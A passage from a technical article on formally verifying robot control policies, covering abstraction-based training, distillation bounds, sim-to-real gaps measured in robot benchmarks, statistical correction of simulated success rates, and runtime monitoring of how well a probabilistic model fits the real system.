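The engineer can remove such switches by training a policy that cannot make them. In *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021), Jin, Zhang and colleagues give the network the limits of the current cell as input instead of the exact situation. For a car at position 0.19 with speed 0.01, the input might be "position 0 to 0.2, speed 0 to 0.02". All situations in the cell produce the same input and therefore the same action. The verifier only has to query the network once per cell, so the network's size no longer matters for verification.

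The size of the cells then affects how well the robot performs. In the experiments, coarser cells lowered the reward for the mountain car and for the cart and pole, but made almost no difference to the pendulum. Finer cells made verification slower. For the cart and pole, the program had examined ten million abstract states after more than four hours and still had not finished.

Trainify automates this compromise. It trains a policy on coarse cells and checks whether the policy meets the requirements. If the policy violates one, Trainify splits the cells where the violation occurs, continues training on the finer cells and checks again. Some of these violations may be impossible in the real system, but Trainify splits the cells anyway, which adds rounds of training and checking.

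Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six control tasks with 16 combinations of network and requirement. Trainify verified all 16, and simulation found no violations. For conventionally trained policies, a separate verification tool succeeded in eight cases, and simulation found violations in three of the others. Trainify's average reward was higher than that of conventional training in four of ten comparisons, the same in four and lower in two. The two lower rewards were on the same task, where Trainify scored −29 against −26 with one network and −27 against −24 with the other.

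These tasks have known equations and no randomness, so the results are proofs of requirements rather than probabilities. Giving every situation in a cell the same action does not make the cell lumpable, because the same push can move two cars from one cell into different cells. If the cells leave out alignment, the new policy cannot respond to it, even if the robot has a sensor for it.

In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) run an already trained policy and use the records to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code. Here the code is one of finitely many abstract states. The training also produces a finite MDP on these states and a simpler policy that chooses its action from the abstract state alone. This distilled policy can run in both the MDP and the original environment,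 so the engineer can compare the two directly.

The guarantee rests on a quantity that the engineer can estimate by sampling. For each situation the distilled policy visits, the engineer compares the real probabilities of the next abstract state with those in the model, using the total variation distance. Let L be the average of these distances. Let D be the average difference between the real and the modelled chance of reaching the goal, where each step of delay multiplies the value of success by a discount γ below 1. After one step, the difference is still D on average, and the error in the transition adds at most L. Therefore:

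- D ≤ γ(D + L)
- D ≤ γL/(1 − γ)

With a discount of γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.099 when L = 0.001. When L = 0.01, it is 0.99, which is too loose to be useful. A discount closer to 1 brings the discounted value closer to the plain probability of success, but it also loosens the limit. Even at γ = 0.99, a success after 100 steps counts for only 0.37.

The guarantee covers the average error over the situations the policy visits in the long run, so the error from one unusual start can be much larger. Delgrange and colleagues also assume a single long-run distribution, which the transfer-operator bounds require too.

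Training on cells and distillation both produce a new policy, and the verified result applies to that policy, not the original. If the original succeeds in 95% of rollouts and the distilled version in 90%, a verified probability of 0.90 matches the distilled version perfectly but does not measure the original's performance. The engineer should run both policies from the same starts and report the difference in performance next to the verified probability.

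### Adjusting the model until the numbers match

The easiest way to remove the gap in the two-door example is to refit the old four-cell chain to the 1,000 new rollouts with 80% aligned starts. A chain fitted by counting transitions reproduces the data it was fitted to, so its prediction becomes exactly 0.698. But the cells still leave out alignment, so the gap will return the next time the mix of starts changes.

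Choosing settings after seeing the answer has a similar effect. In the electron model, a state counts as safe if its probability of avoiding the obstacle is at least 1 − β. The 31-state model with β = 0.05 matches the true share, while the 15-state model with β = 0.25 overestimates it after four steps. Banse and colleagues call 0.05 reasonable for this example, where the true share is known, but an engineer with a new robot would have to choose β without knowing it.

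Separate batches of rollouts for building, diagnosis and the final test guard against this:

1. Before collecting data, write down the property, the time limit, the starting situations, the acceptable margin and the largest number of revisions.
2. Use the building batch to choose the cells and estimate the transitions.
3. Use the diagnosis batch to look for gaps and choose a repair. After each revision, collect a new diagnosis batch. The old one can join the building data if its starts have the same mix.
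4. Stop when the model is within the margin on a new diagnosis batch, or when the revisions run out.
5. Freeze the policy, the simulator, the cells and the probabilities. Then run the final test once, with new starts and random seeds.

The stopping rule should treat errors in both directions alike, which LAR's does not.

If the model fails the final test, the engineer can use that batch for diagnosis, but the final test of the next version needs a new batch. Repeated final tests need the same kind of correction as tests of several properties. For example, to allow five attempts with an overall error of 5%, the engineer should limit the error of each to 1%.

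If the repaired two-door chain is correct, about 2,200 rollouts to build it and another 2,200 to test it would give it a 95% chance of passing a single final test with a margin of 0.05. Some of the test runs should use a mix of starts that no earlier batch contained. When 20% of the robots are aligned, for example, the true success rate is 0.362. The chain that records alignment predicts this rate, but the refitted four-cell chain still predicts 0.698.

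## Does agreement with a simulator carry over to the real robot?

Agreement with a simulator carries over only as far as the simulator matches the real robot. Suppose the simulated floor has too much friction. On the real, smoother floor, an aligned robot passes each door with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, and a misaligned one with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5. The real chance of passing both doors is then 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.40. The chain and the simulator both still give 0.53, because the engineer counted the chain's transitions in that simulator's rollouts, so the chain has the same friction error. Adding rollouts or splitting cells would not remove this error.

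Let A be the model checker's prediction, S the probability of success in the simulator and R the probability on the real robot. Then:

- |A − R| ≤ |A − S| + |S − R|

The first term on the right is the abstraction's error, measured by comparing its predictions with rollouts. The second is the simulator's error. The inequality holds for one property and one distribution of starts, so A, S and R must use the same time limit, definition of success and mix of starting situations. The two errors can partly cancel. In the first round of the handover study, PRISM's result was 0.20 above the simulation's, but the simulation's was 0.08 below the physical robot's, so PRISM's result was only 0.12 above the robot's.

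### How large the simulator's error can be

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) measured the second term directly for a cheap robot arm that moves household objects. Each of five policies ran on the same 45 layouts, once in a simulator and once on the real arm, with its weights unchanged. Four are neural networks whose training for this task used only simulated demonstrations. The fifth is a language model that writes control code and uses one of those networks, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

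| Policy | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

The five policies rank in the same order in both columns, but the gap between the columns varies too much for a single correction to fit them all. One cause of the gap was that the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily. An abstraction that matched the simulator to within 0.05 for GR00T N1.7 could still differ from the real arm's success rate by 0.36. The real rate is itself uncertain, since 11 successes in 45 runs give a 95% Wilson interval from 0.14 to 0.39.

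Hickok recommends reading simulated success rates as upper bounds on real ones. All five totals fit that advice, but another policy's total might not. In 57 of the 225 pairs of runs, the policy succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 it succeeded only on the real arm.

The gap can be much larger in tasks that depend on contact forces. *CoRMA* (2026) compares methods for assembling parts. One of them, FORGE, almost always succeeded at meshing gears and inserting pegs in simulation, but in real attempts it succeeded only 25.0% of the time with gears and 12.5% with pegs. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only tens of real attempts, but chance can't explain a drop that large.

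### Policies verified in simulation and then tried on hardware

Two other studies put learned policies on real robots after checking them in simulation, but neither measured the gap between the two. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) checks recorded runs against timed rules and uses the violations to guide retraining. One of its policies steers a TurtleBot3 around obstacles. In 100 simulated runs per version, the share that obeyed a rule against long sharp turns rose from 9% to 36% after retraining.

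The group then drove the real robot with both versions. Both reached the goal, and the retrained one took a smoother path, although it turned more often than in simulation. The paper gives neither the number of real runs nor the share that obeyed the rule. Its abstract reports a 27% improvement on the real robot, but the only matching figure in the paper is a rise of 27 percentage points in simulation. The real arena was 2.5 metres square instead of 5, and the robot drove at half speed, so even with a full count, the real and simulated runs would have differed in their starts and driving conditions.

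Curcio and colleagues tested their statistically verified controllers on a physical cart and pole and on a quadrotor. In simulation, neither version of the cart controller violated a safety limit, which puts the violation probability at no more than 1% with 99% confidence. On the real cart, however, the version trained with noise settled in 58 steps from a start 0.10 metres off target, while the other took 770.

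The cart started from three distances, with and without a large fan blowing at it. The paper reports settling times and tracking errors but no failure probability, and it does not state how often the group repeated each test. To support the same 1% limit on hardware, the group would need 459 runs without a violation, each starting from a random point in the verified region. At 20 seconds per run, that would take about two and a half hours plus resets, which is realistic for a cart and pole.

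The quadrotor tests show that a result from one simulator may not hold even in another. Two policies from the first stage of training passed the statistical check in the simulator PyBullet, but neither completed a course of waypoints in Gazebo. The course may have taken the quadrotor outside the small region the check covered, in which case the failures would not contradict the check's result.

### Correcting the simulator with a few real runs

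Engineers can use a small number of real runs to correct a success rate estimated from many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which they simulate the policy from many starts, repeat a random selection of those starts on the robot, and add the average difference (real minus simulated) to the simulated success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 530 of 1,000 simulated runs. The engineers repeat 50 of those starts on the robot, and the policy succeeds in 20 of them, compared with 27 in simulation. The average difference is (20 − 27)/50 = −0.14, so the corrected estimate is 0.53 − 0.14 = 0.39.

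The method also gives a confidence interval for the real success rate. A poor simulator makes this interval wider but never invalid. In tests with two kinds of learned policy, the method needed 20–25% fewer hardware runs to reach the same precision.

The saving depends on how often the simulator and the robot agree on individual starts. In Hickok's experiment they disagreed in 67 of 225 pairs. The difference between the paired outcomes has a variance of about 0.25, compared with about 0.23 for the real outcomes alone. For the average over all five policies, the simple correction would therefore have been slightly less precise than counting the real successes alone.

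The mathematics does not require the prediction to come from a simulator, so an engineer could use the model checker's value for each starting cell instead. The real runs would then correct the abstraction's error and the simulator's error together. Badithela and colleagues do not try this.

### Bounding the gap at every step

A success rate summarises the whole run, so it does not show where the simulator and the robot diverge. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) instead bounds the gap at each step between a deterministic mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random behaviour. For each state variable, such as a coordinate of the robot's position, the gap function is an upper limit on the difference between the model's prediction for the next step and the simulator's average value. This limit may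 depend on the robot's current state and the command it receives.

The group constructs the function from simulator data:

1. They choose sample states so densely that every possible state lies close to one of them, and list a finite number of commands.
2. For each sample state and command, they run the simulator for one step 1,000 times and average the results.
3. They fit a simple function that lies above all the measured differences and has the lowest possible maximum.
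4. They add one margin for sampling error and another for the states between the samples.

The first margin requires an upper limit on the simulator's variance, and the second requires Lipschitz constants. In the experiments, the group estimated both from data, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

A controller designed on the equations can then treat the gap as a disturbance and prepare for the worst one allowed. The controllers in the study come from a synthesis program and are not learned policies. In Gazebo, an earlier controller that ignored the simulator's randomness steered a TurtleBot into an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from one start. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, with a stated guarantee of 95.95%. For a pendulum, the earlier controller let the speed leave the permitted range. With the new one, the average of 1,000 runs stayed inside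 that range, with a stated guarantee of 93.8%.

Both guarantees concern the average path. If half the runs hit a pillar on the left and half hit one on the right, the average path passes safely between the pillars. The 1,000 runs without a collision are therefore separate evidence about individual runs. With 95% confidence, the collision probability from that start in that simulator is below 0.003.

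The 95.95% also applies to any single pair of state and command, not to the whole function at once. The proof bounds the sampling error for one pair at a time, and the allowed error does not grow with the number of sampled pairs. With the variances and margins printed for the TurtleBot, the paper's formula gives only about 57%. The printed gap is about 0.11 in each position coordinate, but the robot can move at most 0.01 in one step. No controller could overcome a disturbance of 0.11 at every step, so the group presumably used a smaller gap or longer steps.

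MOSAIC needs exact equations for the surroundings. Widening each box of successors by the size of the gap would not reliably make up for inexact equations, because the boxes have to contain every possible next state and the gap function limits only the average.

Agreement with the simulator does not yet show agreement with the real robot, because Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measurements on a real robot to future work. Repeating their procedure on a real TurtleBot would take 51 days for a single state, given 1,000 repeats of each of the 441 possible commands and ten seconds per reset.

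### Scoring the model while the robot runs

Another approach skips the simulator and tests the finite model on the robot itself. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" to mean the fit between a probabilistic model and the system it describes. At each step, the monitor records the model's probabilities for the next state, scores them against the state that occurs, and updates an interval for the average score so far. Peper and colleagues' conformance test instead evaluates a finished batch of runs from new surroundings.

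One such score is the Brier score. For each possible next state, the monitor takes the difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 if the state occurred, 0 if not), squares it and adds up the results. The score runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Suppose the true pass rate at a door is 0.7:

| Predicted pass rate | Score after a pass | Score after a failure | Expected score |
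|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.7 × 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.44 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so no prediction has a better expected score than the true probabilities. But even a perfect model scores 0.42 for this door, and a perfect model of a fair coin scores 0.50. A score of 0.44 could therefore come from a wrong model of this door or a perfect model of a less predictable one.

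The monitor also scores a second model on the same steps and estimates the difference in their scores. The second model can be one the engineer already trusts, or a crude one that gives every possible next state the same probability. If the whole interval for the difference lies on one side of zero, one model has predicted better so far. The intervals form a confidence sequence, so they remain valid whenever the engineer stops. The method does not assume that the real system is a Markov chain or that it stays the same over time.

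Comparison with a well-chosen reference can reveal a missing variable. At door 1, with the original mix of starts, the fitted two-door chain has an expected score of 0.42. A chain that records alignment predicts 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the alignment, and has an expected score of 0.34. By the paper's formula, detecting this difference at 95% confidence would take about 1,250 attempts at the door. Distinguishing a prediction of 0.7 from one of 0.6 would take about 5,300, because their expected scores differ by only 0.02.

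Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on eight Markov chains from PRISM's benchmark suite, not on robots. They distorted each chain in two ways and ran each comparison five times for up to 1,000 steps. The first distortion made likely transitions unlikely and vice versa, and the monitor identified these models as worse than the true chain after 29 to 52 steps on average. The second added a little random noise to the probabilities. The monitor detected it in five chains, after 71 to 105 steps on average, but had no conclusive result for the other three after 1,000 steps. An update took about 0.26 milliseconds even with a million possible next states, which is fast enough for most robots.

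Small errors are hard to detect because the score squares them. With two possible outcomes, an error of 0.005 in a probability changes the expected score by 0.00005. In an earlier example, errors of that size changed the chance of eventual success from 0.5 to 0.75, so a good average score does not bound |A − R|.

The engineer can give more weight to the transitions that matter for the property. In one of the paper's examples, the model has a group of states that the system can never leave, and the predicted probability of safety is 0.9. The real system can leave the group and eventually reaches an unsafe state, so the true probability is 0. A monitor that gave extra weight to departures from the group detected the error sooner than the ordinary monitor. The paper has no general way to derive such weights from a property, so engineers have to choose them by hand.

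The monitor also needs to observe the system's state at every step. A simulator can supply the exact position of every object, but a real robot has to estimate it from its sensors. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out that safety checks that read a simulator's state need a perception system on a real robot. If that system misidentifies the robot's cell, the monitor scores the wrong prediction, and a correct model can look inaccurate.

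The intervals describe only the steps that the monitor has observed. If the robot has driven only on dry floors, they provide no evidence about the model's predictions for wet floors.
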